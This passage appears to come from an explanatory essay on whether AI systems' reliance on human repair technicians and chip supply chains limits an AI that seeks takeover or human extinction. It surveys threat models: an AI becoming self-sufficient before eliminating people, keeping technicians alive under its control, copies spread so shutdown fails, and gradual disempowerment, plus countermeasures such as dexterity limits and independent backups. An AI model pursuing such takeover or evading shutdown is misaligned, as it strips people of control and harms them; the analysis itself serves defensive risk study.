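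Refusing to supply chips would be a better defense against such an AI than refusing to do repairs. At a single site, a handful of willing technicians could replace those who refused, and the work is quick to learn. To be effective, a refusal to do repairs would have to include almost everyone qualified, at every site that held a copy of the AI, and last for months or years.

People who wanted to stop an AI would normally use a faster method than refusing repairs, such as cutting the power. Refusing repairs matters mainly when they can't use a faster method, perhaps because they have lost access to the controls or don't know where all the copies are. It then limits how long the AI can last without help, but it's far too slow to use in an emergency.

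*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes how people could know what an AI is doing and still decide to keep it running. If hospitals, banks and communications networks rely on an AI system, switching it off seriously disrupts them. An organization may have the legal authority and physical access to stop the system, but no workable alternative to it. The longer the organization relies on the AI, the more its staff lose the skills needed to work without it. People and the AI then depend on each other, and people may find it harder to manage without the AI than the AI does to manage without a particular group of technicians.

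### Extinction, takeover and gradual loss of control

How much protection the need for human repair provides depends on the outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

| Outcome | What the AI would still need from people | Protection from the need for repair |
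|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing, since nobody would be left | Strong until machines can do all the work |
| Takeover with people kept working | Repairs, power and chips | Some people are safer, but they have little control |
| Gradual loss of control | The same, and people provide it willingly | Very little |

The argument that needing human repair restrains an AI is strongest in the case of deliberate human extinction. As Cotra also says in *Self-sufficient AI*, an AI that planned ahead would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last person. Otherwise it would destroy itself too. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ on how long this protection would last, and it doesn't cover an AI that is reckless or mistaken about its own abilities.

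Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Slave owners and occupying armies have always depended on the people they controlled. A LessWrong reader expects that a power-seeking AI would find it easiest to keep some humans around, possibly for generations. The need for repairs would then give the AI a reason to keep technicians alive and fed, but not to respect their wishes or to protect people whose work it didn't need. The long chip supply chain protects many more people than data center repair does, because it depends on many more workers.

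If people lose control to AI gradually, there may never be a moment when anyone thinks of refusing to maintain the machines. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, from a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, one respondent distinguishes a sudden seizure of power by a rogue AI from a slow process that the respondent and others call gradual disempowerment. In the slow process, companies and governments hand over one task after another because it saves money or works better. Technicians go on replacing servers because it's their job. *Liberty by Design* argues that people still hold ultimate power today because an institution fails if they leave it, and that automation removes this check. Data center technicians could still walk out as long as robots couldn't replace them, but that would help little if the rest of society depended on the machines they maintained.

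Some people would therefore deliberately keep AI dependent on human repair. Lee proposes keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. A reader of Understanding AI goes further and suggests banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers continue to need people to maintain them. Another reader would allow repair robots, but only under the control of on-site operators, each responsible for up to ten robots. The first reader objects that inspectors can see how dexterous a robot is but can't easily tell whether it has a wireless connection. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, and cluster operators who are already short of technicians would have strong reasons to break it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends measures that organizations could take on their own, such as keeping independent backup systems, retaining staff who still know how to do the work,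 and regularly practicing running without the AI.
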